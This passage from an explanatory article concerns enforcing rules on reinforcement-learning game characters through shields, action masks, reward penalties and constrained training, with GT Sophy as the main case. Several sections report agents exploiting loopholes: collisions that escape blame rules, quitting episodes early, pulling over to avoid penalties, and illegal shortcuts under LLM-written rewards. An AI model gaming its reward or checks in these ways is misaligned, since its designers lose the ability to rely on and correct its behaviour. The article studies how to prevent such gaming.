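A supervisor of this kind is easier to change than a policy that has learned the rule. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022), Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues point out that their supervisor checks the rules afresh during play, whereas a shield like that of Alshiekh and colleagues must be prepared before play starts. The logic Neufeld's team uses can express exceptions, as well as duties that apply only after a violation, such as a guard's duty to fetch a healer if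 it has injured someone. Research on shields has also moved towards rules that change. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) concerns shields for rules with adjustable parameters, which could include the length of the warning in the drawbridge example.

### Rules with gaps

Hard rules can omit cases they should cover. Suppose an update to the guard's game adds a travelling merchant and nobody labels him as a civilian, so the guard can attack him. The designers can prevent this by reversing the rule, so that the guard may attack only characters labelled as hostile. If someone then forgets to label a bandit, the guard ignores him, which is a much less serious mistake than killing a merchant. Developers can use a similar allowlist for characters that run on language models.

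Even a complete list of forbidden actions may not prevent the forbidden result. In the vegetarian game, the blue ghost and a power pellet can be in the same place. The ghost is not yet scared as Pac-Man moves towards them, so the supervisor allows the move, and Pac-Man eats both together. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023), which uses a different formal language for the rules, also reports that Pac-Man can eat the pellet first and then the ghost.

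Neufeld and colleagues found the problem because their supervisor saves a report of the game state whenever a violation occurs. They used these reports to identify four places in the maze where Pac-Man might be unable to comply, and added a rule against approaching them when a ghost was near. In the next 100 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts, compared with one before. That is too small a change to prove much, but the reports give a reason to expect the new rule to help. The share of games won fell from 94% to 87%. This could also be chance, but avoiding parts of the maze may well make winning harder.

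Learned characters are especially likely to find gaps in hard rules, because a hard rule blocks an action without changing the reward. Suppose a guard earns reward for keeping the market quiet, and a noisy baker lowers that reward. If the guard cannot attack the baker, it may learn to lure a wild boar to his stall so that the boar attacks him. The designers could forbid luring animals, but the guard might find another way to silence the baker, so they would do better to stop rewarding silence. If they can define the bad result precisely, they can also write a rule against the result itself and enforce it with a shield, though the shield's model of the game would have to include the boar.

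### States with no permitted action

Sometimes every available action breaks a rule. For example, Pac-Man may be between two scared ghosts, and either could move into his cell if he stays where he is. An ordinary action mask blocks nothing in this case. If it replaces all four scores in Huang and Ontañón's example with the same huge negative number, the scores are equal again, and softmax gives each forbidden action a probability of 0.25.

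The simplest remedy is to always leave one harmless action available. The town guard, for example, can stand still instead of attacking. Standing still isn't safe on a drawbridge that is about to open, so designers need a shield there to keep the guard from getting trapped. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields always leave at least one permitted action, provided the model is correct and the character starts in the winning region.

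In some games, no action guarantees that the character will follow every rule. Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor then scores each action by the number of rules it complies with minus the number it violates, and permits the actions with the highest score. If several tie, the policy chooses among them. Counting rules this way can give bad results when some rules matter more than others. Suppose a guard must either hit a civilian or both leave its post and block a doorway. It would hit the civilian, because that breaks only one rule. To prevent this, the designers would need to rank the rules first.

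### Models that do not match the game

A shield's guarantee holds only if the game matches the model. If a player can shove the guard back onto the bridge, but the model doesn't include shoving, the guard may be on tile 3 with one move left. Alshiekh and colleagues' method for building shields treats an event outside the model as a win for the character, because the shield only has to work in worlds that fit the model. After such an event, the shield has no grounds for blocking any action, so it may stop working without any visible error.

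Such surprises are common in released games, and the developers of *ARC Raiders* could hardly have modelled their robot's route into the dome beforehand. Studios can compare the model's predictions with the real game during testing and record every mismatch. They can also switch the character to a simple scripted behaviour when a mismatch occurs, and check the model again whenever an update changes how characters move.

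A more cautious model reduces the risk but restricts the character more. If the model allows for a shove at any moment, the designers may have to ring the bell earlier or keep the guard off the bridge. This type of shield also ignores how likely an event is. If the bell can ring at any time, the shield treats tile 3 as unsafe even if the bell rings only once a year. Some tools, such as Tempest (2021), build shields that take probabilities into account. A designer who can tolerate a very small risk might prefer that approach, but it no longer guarantees that the character will never break the rule.

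### When blocking costs good play

A hard rule can prevent a character from discovering the best way to play. Designers intend some of the resulting loss in score. The vegan rule, for example, lowers the highest possible score in the *Pac-Man* experiment from 2,170 to 1,370, because eating ghosts is worth 800 points. A rule becomes a problem when it also blocks harmless actions or stops the policy from learning how useful they are.

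Blocking actions during training can prevent an agent from finding the best route. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) gives the example of an agent on a 4×4 grid. If the agent may move right only after moving up twice in a row, it can never move right from either of the two bottom rows. If the best route runs along the bottom, training will not find it. A rule against moving right twice in a row is less damaging, because the agent can still try moving right from the same square after arriving from another direction.

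Chen's remedy is to block actions according to the sequence of actions that led to a state, so that every action remains available on some visits to that state. Chen also gives a condition for checking in advance whether the agent can still learn the policy that would be best without the rule. But the check requires a fully known game with no randomness, which excludes almost any game with human players. It is most useful for restrictions that apply only during training, because a character cannot use the best policy if that policy breaks a rule still enforced in the released game.

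For permanent rules, designers can at least keep the blocking narrow. Alshiekh and colleagues designed their shields to block an action only if, according to the model, it could make a violation unavoidable. How the shield picks a replacement also matters. In their 15×9 grid world, the agent found the best route only when it could rank three actions and received no penalty for unsafe choices. Otherwise, it settled for a worse route. A studio can compare the character's results with and without the shield in a test build, and examine the places where the shield intervenes often.

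### Policies that never learned the rule

A mask can stop a character from taking forbidden actions without teaching it to avoid them. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average return fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest. On the largest map, the agents tried to command nonexistent units about 150 times per episode, out of at most 200 actions. They still did far better there than the penalised agents, so they had learned something useful. But training had not directly lowered the scores of the masked actions, because the gradient for those scores was zero.

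Replacing actions after the policy chooses them causes a related problem. Spieker notes that the policy gets no signal that outside code has replaced its action, and that the reward it receives is for the replacement. Suppose the guard tries to attack the baker, and the shield makes it salute instead. If saluting earns a reward and training credits that reward to the attack, the guard will try to attack more often. Players would see only the salutes until someone switched the shield off.

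Spieker recommends applying the mask inside the policy, so that the reward goes to the action the character actually performed. The microRTS results show that this still does not teach the policy to avoid blocked actions. The most reliable remedy is to ship the mask or shield with the character and test that every version of the game applies it. Alshiekh and colleagues likewise say that a shield that replaces actions must stay active after training, even if training penalised the policy's unsafe choices.

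Developers can also teach the rule during training, so that the policy rarely needs the mask. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses a supervisor's verdicts as punishments while the policy learns, and tests this on a small version of *Pac-Man* with one ghost. This makes the policy less dependent on the supervisor but gives up some of the convenience of a separate rule. AIhub describes a related technique, normative restraining bolts, which penalises violations of social, legal or ethical norms. Developers have to tune the penalties by trial and error and retrain the policy when the norms change. A newer version, ordered normative restraining bolts, is meant to avoid these problems by treating each norm as a separate objective.

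## Setting reward penalties by hand

A reward penalty trains the policy to avoid violations, so the released character, unlike one constrained by a mask, needs no extra code to block them. But this works only if the penalty exceeds the reward gained from the violation, and designers who set the penalty by hand can easily set it too low.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a violation gains a character g points of return compared with the best alternative that follows the rules. The game's test catches the violation in a fraction q of cases, and the reward function deducts w points each time. On average the violation then gains g − q·w points, so it still gives a higher return than following the rules when g is greater than q·w.

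If a racing car gains 5 points by shoving a rival off the track, and a test recognises 40% of such shoves, the penalty w must exceed 5 / 0.4 = 12.5 for shoving to lose points on average. With a penalty of 10, twice the gain, each shove would still earn 1 point on average, and training would make shoving more common.

Training can change q, because there are many ways to shove a car and the policy gets the most reward from those that the test tends to miss. If it learns a kind of shove that the test catches only 10% of the time, w must exceed 50. If the test never catches it, no penalty is large enough, and the designers have to improve the test instead.

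Delay weakens a penalty too. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes GT Sophy, a racing agent trained to make ten decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.9896. With those settings, a deduction ten seconds away counts for about 35% of its full size. If the deduction for a shove came ten seconds after the gain, w would have to exceed about 36. A penalty therefore works best at the step where the violation happens, but at that step it is not yet clear whether the rival will recover or spin off.

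### When quitting is the best move

Designers often deduct a little reward at every step so that a character doesn't dawdle. *DeepCrawl*, for example, deducts 0.01 per action. If the deduction is too large, ending the episode early can become the character's best choice.

Suppose a character has to reach a treasure room 200 steps away. It earns 10 points for arriving and loses 0.1 points per step, and falling into a pit ends the episode with no further penalty. Walking to the treasure earns 10 − 200 × 0.1 = −10 points. If the pit is five steps away, jumping in loses only 0.5 points, so the policy with the highest return jumps into the pit. Discounting doesn't change this. At γ = 0.99, the return is about −7.3 for the walk and −0.5 for the pit.

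With a step penalty of 0.04, walking to the treasure would earn 2 points and falling into the pit would lose 0.2, so a skilled character would walk. But a beginner that spends 200 steps on every attempt and finds the treasure only one time in ten would average 1 − 8 = −7 points by walking, so it may learn to choose the pit before it learns the route. The designers could instead keep the original step penalty and deduct more than 9.5 points for falling in, but they would have to do the same for every other way to end the episode.

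The same problem can arise when designers punish a violation by ending the episode. This works only if the character would otherwise have earned more reward. If it would have kept losing points, ending early leaves it with a higher total. Rewarding the character for every step it survives causes the opposite problem, because it can then gain more reward by never finishing.

GT Sophy's practice runs each stopped after 150 seconds, but the simplified code that Wurman's team published treats racing as a task that never ends, so a car could not escape later penalties by crashing. A constant penalty per step still worked badly as a main reward. In Nature's *Peer Review File* for the paper, a reviewer quotes a finding from the first draft that an agent trained this way did not learn to complete the track. The penalty is the same whether the car moves forward or stands still, so on its own it doesn't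 help an untrained agent learn which way to go.

### Penalties that cancel out

Bonuses and deductions along the way can change which policy is best, as the target points did for OpenAI's boat. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that they cannot do so if they take this form:

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here F is the extra reward for a step, s is the state before the step, and s′ is the state after it. The potential, Φ, is a number that the designers assign to each state. This technique is called potential-based shaping. Aytemiz and colleagues proposed it to game developers as a more robust way to combine several sources of reward.

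Suppose the designers give tiles at the edge of a lava pool a potential of −10 and all other tiles a potential of 0, with γ = 0.99. The character loses 9.9 points when it steps onto the edge. If it steps off at the next step, it gains 10 points, which discounting reduces to 9.9, so the loss and gain cancel. If it stays longer, it gains 0.1 points for each extra step, which exactly offsets the extra discounting of the 10 points. Over a whole episode, the potentials in between cancel, and the discounted total is −Φ(start) whatever the character does, provided the designers set the potential at the end of the episode to zero.

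Potential-based shaping is useful when designers want to help a character learn without changing what it should eventually do. For example, it can penalise a character for approaching lava, so that the character doesn't have to fall in to learn of the danger. But a penalty for shoving has to lower the return of policies that shove relative to those that don't. Potential-based shaping changes the return of both by the same amount, so if shoving was the best policy before, it still is. A penalty meant to change the best policy therefore cannot take this form, and its designers lose the guarantee that comes with it.

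### The reward for GT Sophy

Sony AI built GT Sophy to race the world's best players of *Gran Turismo Sport*. Its main reward was how far it had advanced along the track's centre line since the last step. The team added penalties for leaving the track, hitting walls and skidding.

The off-track penalty improved every aspect of driving the team measured. In solo laps at the Lago Maggiore track, agents trained with the penalty stayed within the track limits on 98% of laps and averaged 114.47 seconds per lap, compared with 90% and 115.07 seconds for agents trained without it. Staying on the track is part of driving fast, so the penalty and the main reward mostly encouraged the same behaviour.

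Racing against other cars was harder. An agent rewarded only for progress learned to follow a fast opponent, because this earned plenty of reward without risking a crash. The team therefore added a bonus for gaining distance on nearby cars and an equal deduction for losing it. The deduction stops a car from earning points by repeatedly dropping back and overtaking the same rival. However, the bonus also gave agents more incentive to push rivals out of the way.

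In these races, human judges called stewards review collisions and decide who, if anyone, deserves a penalty. The game then forces the offender to slow to 100 km/h in certain parts of the track. Some contact is acceptable, and the stewards consider the context, such as what happens to the cars afterwards. GT Sophy could detect only that contact had occurred. One of Nature's reviewers suggested that etiquette simply meant that certain collisions were not allowed. The researchers replied that the criteria for banning a collision were imprecise and depended on context.

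### Three attempts at a collision penalty

Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes how the team arrived at its final penalties. The team first penalised the agent for every collision, whoever caused it. In early tests the agents sometimes braked too cautiously behind opponents and gave way when opponents approached. To show the effect more clearly, the researchers trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It could not end the race, so it avoided the penalty by pulling over to the side of the road, waiting for the other cars to pass, and then driving on alone.

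Wurman and colleagues then tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier to assign blame but had too few labelled collisions, so they wrote rules by hand, using the data they had and conversations with stewards. Every version of these rules had loopholes that let the agent hit opponents without a penalty. They report that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive.

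A rule may recognise most of the collisions a human driver would cause but few of those a trained agent learns to cause, since training selects for collisions that go unpunished. Raising the penalty weight w cannot compensate if q, the share of the agent's collisions that the rule recognises, is close to zero.

Just over a week before its first public match in July 2021, the team tested its latest agents against drivers at Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes *Gran Turismo*. The agents rammed opponents and blocked them when they tried to pass. The drivers warned that race officials would disqualify any agent that behaved like this.

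During the remaining week, the team switched to a small penalty for any collision and larger ones for collisions that were probably the agent's fault. The table lists all eight parts of the reward that Wurman's team describes, before weighting.

| Part of the reward | Value at each step | Where used |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or 0 while off the track | All tracks |
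| Off the track | −(time off the track) × speed² | All tracks, but with speed instead of speed² at Sarthe |
| Wall contact | −(time in contact) × speed² | All tracks |
| Tyre slip | −(slip ratio, at most 1) × (slip angle), added up over the tyres | All tracks except Sarthe |
| Passing | Metres gained on each car from 20 m behind to 40 m ahead, negative if lost | All tracks, but not in Sarthe's first and last chicanes |
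| Any collision | −1 if the agent touches another car | All tracks |
| Rear-end collision | −‖v − vᵢ‖² for each car i that is in front and that the agent touches | All tracks |
| Unsporting collision | −1 if the contact meets the conditions described below | Sarthe only |

In the rear-end penalty, v is the agent's velocity, vᵢ is the other car's velocity, and ‖v − vᵢ‖ is their relative speed. The penalty for hitting a car from behind at a relative speed of 10 metres per second is therefore 25 times the penalty at 2 metres per second. The unsporting penalty applies when the agent hits a car from behind or sideswipes it on a straight. It also applies to any collision in a curve, unless the opponent ran into the back of the agent. The researchers multiplied each part by a weight, which they tuned by hand for each track, and added the results.

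The penalty for any collision leaves few loopholes, because it requires no judgement about blame and the game already detects contact. The other two penalties handle the clearest cases, so this one can stay small enough not to make the agent overly cautious. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalties in a later test, the agents became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them far too unsporting.

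In the July event, four copies of GT Sophy raced four leading human players on three tracks. The humans won by 86 points to 70. Sony AI reports that the four agents incurred two collision infractions and one warning between them, while the humans incurred one infraction. GT Sophy was no longer at risk of disqualification, but the reward penalties had not eliminated its violations.

### Why skill changes the effect of a penalty

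The earliest agents became timid when the team penalised every collision, but later ones raced competitively with such a penalty. Sony AI says this was because the agents had become better at driving near other cars and the team had chosen better opponents for training.

An invented example shows how skill can matter so much. Suppose a car can stay behind its rival for 0 points, ram its way past for 5, or attempt a careful pass for 3. Ramming always causes contact. The careful pass causes contact 70% of the time for a beginner but only 10% of the time for a skilled driver. Each contact subtracts w points.

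| w | Ramming | Careful pass, beginner | Careful pass, skilled | Beginner's best choice | Skilled driver's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.9 | 2.7 | Ram | Pass carefully |
| 10 | −5 | −4 | 2 | Stay behind | Pass carefully |
| 40 | −35 | −25 | −1 | Stay behind | Stay behind |

No penalty w would make the careful pass the beginner's best choice. Ramming is better when w is below 5, and staying behind is better when w is above 5. For the skilled driver, the careful pass is best at any w between about 2.2 and 30. A timid or aggressive character may therefore need more practice, or better information about its surroundings, rather than another change to the penalty.

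A penalty can teach a car to brake for a slowing rival only if the policy can detect that the rival is slowing. In one early design, GT Sophy sensed its rivals with virtual rays that returned only distances, so it could not tell directly whether a car ahead was braking, and it could not detect a car between two rays. The final design gave the policy the positions, velocities and accelerations of nearby cars in front and behind.

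### The opponents in training

An agent learns how heavily collisions are penalised, and how to avoid them, from the opponents it faces in training. GT Sophy needed to practise against more than copies of itself, because human drivers may brake a fraction of a second earlier in a difficult corner than it would. An agent that has never encountered this early braking can run into the back of them and be penalised.

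Sony AI tested the effect by training agents with three sets of opponents. One set contained only the game's built-in AI, another contained earlier agents prone to causing accidents, and the third mixed the built-in AI with well-behaved earlier agents. The researchers trained five agents with each set, then raced teams of four at Sarthe against the October 2021 version of GT Sophy. They recorded the team's score, with 19.5 points being a tie, and counted collisions that the agents might have caused.

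The mixed set gave the best results on both measures. Agents trained only with the built-in AI had middling scores and caused many collisions, because they had met too little variety to cope with other drivers. Agents trained with aggressive opponents were uncompetitive because they had learned that being near another car usually led to a collision, so they kept away. Five agents per group is a small sample, but the results are good evidence that the same kind of agent can become reckless or timid depending on the opponents it trains with.

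The July match had exposed a similar weakness. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) describes the last lap at Sarthe, where one of the GT Sophy cars overtook Tomoaki Yamanaka for second place. When Yamanaka attacked again, the car braked and let him through. The researchers found several causes. One was that its training opponents had been too slow to catch up once it had passed them, so it had hardly ever practised being overtaken.

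Wurman and colleagues trained stronger, well-behaved opponents and added a test that recreated Yamanaka's pass so that they could discard agents that braked. They also retrained the agents to close on cars 30 to 70 metres ahead, where GT Sophy had been slowing down unnecessarily. GT Sophy won the October rematch by 104 points to 52. They report that it received two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings, but these incidents are too few to support a comparison.

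### From the matches to the released game

In 2021, GT Sophy had to handle three combinations of car and track. It first appeared in *Gran Turismo 7* in February 2023, on four circuits. According to Sony AI, the permanent version that followed covered nine tracks and more than 340 cars. Gran Turismo (2025) lists 19 supported tracks for version 2.1 as of March 2025. From that month, players could also choose and tune the cars it drives. Version 3.0 came with 50 new races.

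Sony AI says it trained version 2.1 to show more sportsmanship, but its 2026 history of the project gives no collision rates for any released version. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of how the penalties developed. It lists the reward for the GT Sophy agent used as a baseline. That reward includes a penalty intended to reflect who was at fault, based on the squared difference in velocity, and a constant penalty for any collision. The team evidently still tried to judge fault but kept the simpler penalty as well. The newer reward also penalises large changes in steering angle and frequent changes of direction.

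### The cost of tuning by hand

A penalty weight that works on one track may not work on another. Cars were so fast at Sarthe that an off-track penalty based on squared speed would have reached extreme values. The team used plain speed there instead and doubled the penalty in the two hardest chicanes. Raising the any-collision penalty at Sarthe made the agents very timid, so the team added the unsporting penalty for that track only.

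The effect of a weight also depends on the rest of the reward. If designers double the bonus for passing but leave the collision penalty unchanged, they have in effect halved the penalty relative to the bonus, and they may not notice. Designers also can't tell from the weight how many violations will remain. A deduction of 12.5 points per shove could result in one shove per season or one per lap, and they find out which only after training.

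Testing different weights takes time. In Nature's *Peer Review File*, the GT Sophy team explains that each experiment needed 10 to 20 PlayStations for 7 to 12 days, which severely limited how many settings it could try. Testing just three values for each of the eight weights would take 6,561 training runs. A systematic search over penalty weights, such as one by researchers at Ubisoft, still needs a training run for every combination it tries.

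Large penalties can also disrupt learning, as the largest penalty did in microRTS. The squared speeds in GT Sophy's reward sometimes produced such large penalties that training became unstable. The researchers had to cap the size of the updates to the network that estimates returns.

Even with all the reward weights fixed, GT Sophy's performance kept varying after further training had stopped improving it, so one saved version might be slightly better at passing and slightly worse in a chicane than another. The researchers filtered thousands of saved versions by lap time, collisions and time off the track, and then a committee and test drivers chose among the best.

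The start at Sarthe remained difficult because eight cars accelerated from a standstill into a narrow chicane, and the human drivers made the result unpredictable. After trying many variations of the reward, the team used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one after that. In the October race, the GT Sophy car in first position still collided with a human driver in the first chicane and fell to last place, but recovered to win.

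### Penalising side effects that nobody listed

Each of GT Sophy's penalties punishes a specific event, such as touching a wall. A town guard could do damage that its designers never thought to list, such as trampling a garden or knocking over a market stall while chasing a thief. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Alexander Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tested a single penalty meant to discourage side effects in general.

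Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a second goal that has nothing to do with its task. The agent never has to pursue this goal. It only estimates how well it could do so, and pays a penalty whenever an action changes that estimate:

penalty = λ·|Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|

Q(s, a) is the return the agent could expect from the second goal after taking action a in state s, and Q(s, nothing) is the return it could expect after doing nothing. The designers choose λ, which sets the size of the penalty. Walking around a stall hardly changes the return the guard could expect from an unrelated goal, but smashing the stall makes many goals easier or harder to achieve. The penalty may therefore reflect the damage even if the second goal is arbitrary.

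Turner and colleagues tested this in SafeLife, a set of grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread according to simple rules. The agent earns reward for tasks such as building or removing certain patterns, and it can easily wreck others in the process. The researchers generated the second goal automatically, without specifying which patterns to protect. With just one such goal, agents completed their tasks while avoiding many side effects, with a modest drop in performance.

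The penalty appeals to designers because they don't need to list every kind of damage. But the agents did not avoid every side effect, and someone still has to choose λ. If λ is too small, the guard will smash stalls, and if it is too large, the guard may stand still. The penalty also cannot distinguish harmful changes from useful ones. Arresting a thief may change the guard's options more than trampling a garden does, and because the penalty uses the absolute value of the change, the guard is penalised for gaining options as well as for losing them.

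The method also needs a harmless way to do nothing. A guard can stand still, but a car that stops steering at 300 km/h will probably hit a wall, so steering away could be penalised because the outcome differs from the crash. SafeLife's grids are far simpler than a commercial game, where estimating a character's prospects of achieving even one extra goal would be much harder. The penalty seems better suited to a character in a fragile environment than to one whose job is to change its surroundings.

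### Letting a language model write the reward

Ma and colleagues tried to automate the work that had taken GT Sophy's designers years. They gave an LLM, OpenAI's GPT-4o, a one-sentence goal, to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". They also gave it descriptions of the information available in *Gran Turismo 7*, but none of the code that runs the game.

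The model first described the parts of a possible reward in words, then wrote them as code and chose a weight for each. The system generated ten reward functions this way, kept five and trained an agent with each of the five. A second model, GPT-4.1, compared the agents in pairs using video footage and driving data. A person watched the winning agent and wrote comments, which the system gave to the first model along with the winner's reward function and training results. After four rounds, the researchers trained a final agent for the usual length of time.

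Each agent raced four laps against 19 built-in opponents, starting from last place. An agent counted as valid only if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. All ten attempts at the whole process produced valid agents, and three of those finished higher than GT Sophy on average. Eight of ten attempts produced valid agents when the system generated only one reward function per round, but only three did when an LLM's description of the driving replaced the person's comments.

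This result is impressive because the process replaces years of design work with a few written comments, though it covers only one car on one track. The process does not save computing time, since the 20 shorter training runs add up to about four times the length of a full GT Sophy run before the final agent's training begins. In single attempts, the researchers also produced agents that raced in reverse and agents that drifted as much as possible, and people judged both successful.

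The automated process still required testing for loopholes. Some agents took illegal shortcuts, so the researchers had to measure time off the track as well as time in contact with other cars. All 200 generated reward functions that the researchers analysed from the main experiment penalised leaving the track. But a penalty works only if it detects the right event and outweighs what the agent gains by breaking the rule, and the weights in the generated code were guesses.

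Adjusting the weights afterwards was not always enough. The researchers took two reward functions that had produced poor agents and tuned their weights until the rewards almost perfectly matched those of the best function on a sample of driving. Both new agents finished higher than before, but one collided more than expected from the best function's results. Two reward functions can match on a sample of driving and still lead to different behaviour, because training takes the agent into situations outside the sample.

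GPT-4.1, the automated judge, agreed with human experts' preferences 74% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with one another (79%). With video alone, its agreement fell to 63%. It is therefore useful for choosing among several agents, but it could miss a loophole that looks like ordinary driving.

The definition of a valid agent could also miss unsporting driving. It used time in contact and time off the track as proxies for sportsmanship, and its limits came from agents trained with hand-designed rewards. In 2021, Polyphony Digital's drivers complained about aggressive blocking as well as crashes. An agent that blocked a rival for a whole lap without touching it or leaving the track would have passed both tests.

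## Setting a limit and letting training find the penalty

The town guard's designers will accept 1% of steps outside its district, but they don't know whether that requires deducting 0.1 points or 10 for each such step. With constrained reinforcement learning, they set the 1% limit and the training software adjusts the deduction while the character learns.

### Searching for the right penalties

Roy and colleagues at Ubisoft's research lab La Forge and the AI institute Mila measured how hard it is to find good penalties by trial and error. They used the arena in which a character has to reach a goal while looking at a marker, staying off lava and not running out of energy. For each rule they tried seven penalty sizes, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. They trained a new character for 3 million steps with each combination of penalties and tested it on 1,000 episodes.

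| Rules | Training runs | Runs that met every rule and played well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The marker rule was easy because a character can look at a marker while walking almost anywhere, and all seven penalties were large enough to enforce it. Lava lies in the character's way, so most penalties either failed to keep the character out or made it navigate badly. Two runs succeeded, one with penalties of 0.1 and 2 and the other with 0.25 and 1, so a good value for one penalty depends on the value of the other.

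A finer search might have found a combination that worked for all three rules, but trying ten values per rule would take 1,000 runs. Someone who adjusted the penalties after watching each character would probably need far fewer runs, but would have to start again whenever the designers added a rule.

### The constrained problem

The formal name for a task with limits is a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of the states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The constrained version adds a cost for each rule and a limit on that cost:

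maximise J_R(π) subject to Jₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every rule k

Here π is the policy, J_R is its expected return, Jₖ is the expected total of cost k and dₖ is the limit. Most methods for solving this problem combine everything into one formula, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ₁·(J₁(π) − d₁) − λ₂·(J₂(π) − d₂) − …

Each λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a nonnegative number that sets how much its rule counts. Training adjusts the policy to increase L and the multipliers to decrease it. When a character exceeds a limit, the bracket for that rule is positive, so raising its multiplier lowers L. When the character is within the limit, lowering the multiplier lowers L.

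The limits are constants, so they don't affect which policy is best for a given set of multipliers. The policy therefore learns by ordinary reinforcement learning from the reward r − λ₁c₁ − λ₂c₂ − …, where c₁ and c₂ are the costs at the current step. Each multiplier is a reward penalty that the software keeps adjusting. A developer who fixes the multipliers instead is setting the penalties by hand. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) uses this simpler method.

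### Limits as a share of steps

A cost can be any number, such as the damage a character does, but it is hard to guess a sensible limit on total damage. Roy and colleagues point out that other researchers had to train a character without constraints first to see what costs were typical. To avoid this, they allow only costs that are 1 when a violation occurs at a step and 0 otherwise. The average of these indicator costs is the share of steps with a violation, so a limit of 0.01 allows violations in at most 1% of steps.

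Designers can use the same form to require a behaviour. To make the character look at the marker 90% of the time, they reverse the test and limit looking away to 10%.

However, when the limit is on the share of steps that break a rule, a character can meet it in ways the designers didn't intend. A guard that spends six seconds of a one-minute episode outside its district breaks the rule 10% of the time, but it can reduce that to 1% by standing idle inside the district for another nine minutes. Designers who care about the number of violations should limit violations per episode instead, even though that limit is harder to choose.

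### How training adjusts a multiplier

After measuring the violation rate in recent play, the software updates the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, λ + η·(measured rate − limit))

The step size η determines how quickly the multiplier changes. Suppose the guard's multiplier is 0.50, so each step outside the district subtracts half a point from its reward. The guard is outside for 8% of steps, the limit is 1% and η is 2. The new multiplier is 0.50 + 2 × (0.08 − 0.01) = 0.64. With this larger penalty, training eventually reduces the guard's rate to 0.5%. The next update gives 0.64 + 2 × (0.005 − 0.01) = 0.63. The multiplier keeps falling slowly until leaving the district increases the guard's total reward again or the multiplier reaches zero.

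With a strict limit, the multiplier can rise much faster than it falls. Even if the guard never leaves its district, an update lowers the multiplier by only 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, so undoing the single rise from 0.50 to 0.64 takes seven such updates. A character that breaks a rule often early in training may therefore face an excessive penalty long afterwards.

The multiplier may also never settle. Suppose a shortcut through the next district earns the guard 12 extra points per episode of 600 steps but puts it out of bounds for 24 of them, or 4%. At a multiplier of 0.5, the penalty cancels the gain. The guard does best by always taking the shortcut if the multiplier is lower, and by never taking it if the multiplier is higher. To use its full 1% allowance, the guard would have to take the shortcut at random one time in four. As Roy and colleagues note, the best policy under a limit may need such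 randomness, which is never necessary when the only aim is to maximise reward. The multiplier may drift back and forth across 0.5, so a version of the guard saved at one moment may always take the shortcut, while one saved a little later never does.

Training also requires up-to-date measurements. In the arena, Roy and colleagues updated the policy every 200 steps and the multipliers every 2,000, using only the latest 2,000 steps to measure violations. When they had updated the multipliers very often from a larger store of older play, the multipliers overshot because many of the recorded violations came from earlier versions of the policy. They also trained a separate network to estimate each cost, so that changing a multiplier would not make the estimates out of date.

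Rare violations are hard to measure this way. A character exactly at a 1% limit should commit about 20 violations in 2,000 steps, which is enough for a rough estimate. But if the limit is one violation per 600,000 steps, a character exactly at the limit would commit none in about 299 of every 300 batches of that size. The software would then have very little information for setting the penalty.

### Five rules and no progress

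The main experiments by Roy and colleagues used five rules in the arena. The character could look away from the marker for at most 10% of steps and be off the ground for at most 40%. Standing in lava, speeding and having too little energy were each limited to 1%. When testing one rule at a time, the researchers trained characters for 3 million steps and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. The characters learned to reach the goal and stay within the limit, although some rules slowed them down much more than others.

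The researchers then enforced all five rules at once for 10 million steps, again with five seeds. They compared four versions of training:

| Training | Rules | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | Broke all five | Learned very quickly |
| Five limits | Met all five | Did not learn |
| Five limits and a success constraint | Met all five | Learned |
| Five limits and a success constraint that also strengthens the main reward | Met all five | Learned much faster |

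With only the five limits, the character settled on a trivial behaviour that obeyed the rules but did not get it to the goal. Such a behaviour is hard to unlearn because a character that cannot yet navigate incurs several penalties, for touching lava or running too fast, long before it earns the reward for reaching the goal.

One of the researchers' changes to the standard method concerns the multiplier, which normally has no upper bound. If a character takes a long time to learn a rule, the penalty can grow until it disrupts all other learning. To demonstrate this, they gave a character an impossible rule, never to touch the ground, and replaced it with a feasible one after 7.5 million steps. By then the ordinary multiplier had grown so large that training had collapsed.

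Their remedy, multiplier normalisation, passes the multipliers through softmax, the function that action masks use to turn scores into probabilities:

λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Training now adjusts the scores z, while a₀ is a score for the main reward. The multipliers and the weight of the main reward always add up to 1, so no penalty can grow without limit, though one rule can still dominate. Training stayed stable in the experiment with the impossible rule.

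But increasing the rules' weights now reduces the main reward's weight. Suppose a₀ is 0 and the character is still struggling with all five rules, each with a score of 3. Each rule then has a weight of about 0.2, which leaves about 0.01 for the main reward. The character has almost no incentive to look for the goal until it learns to follow the rules.

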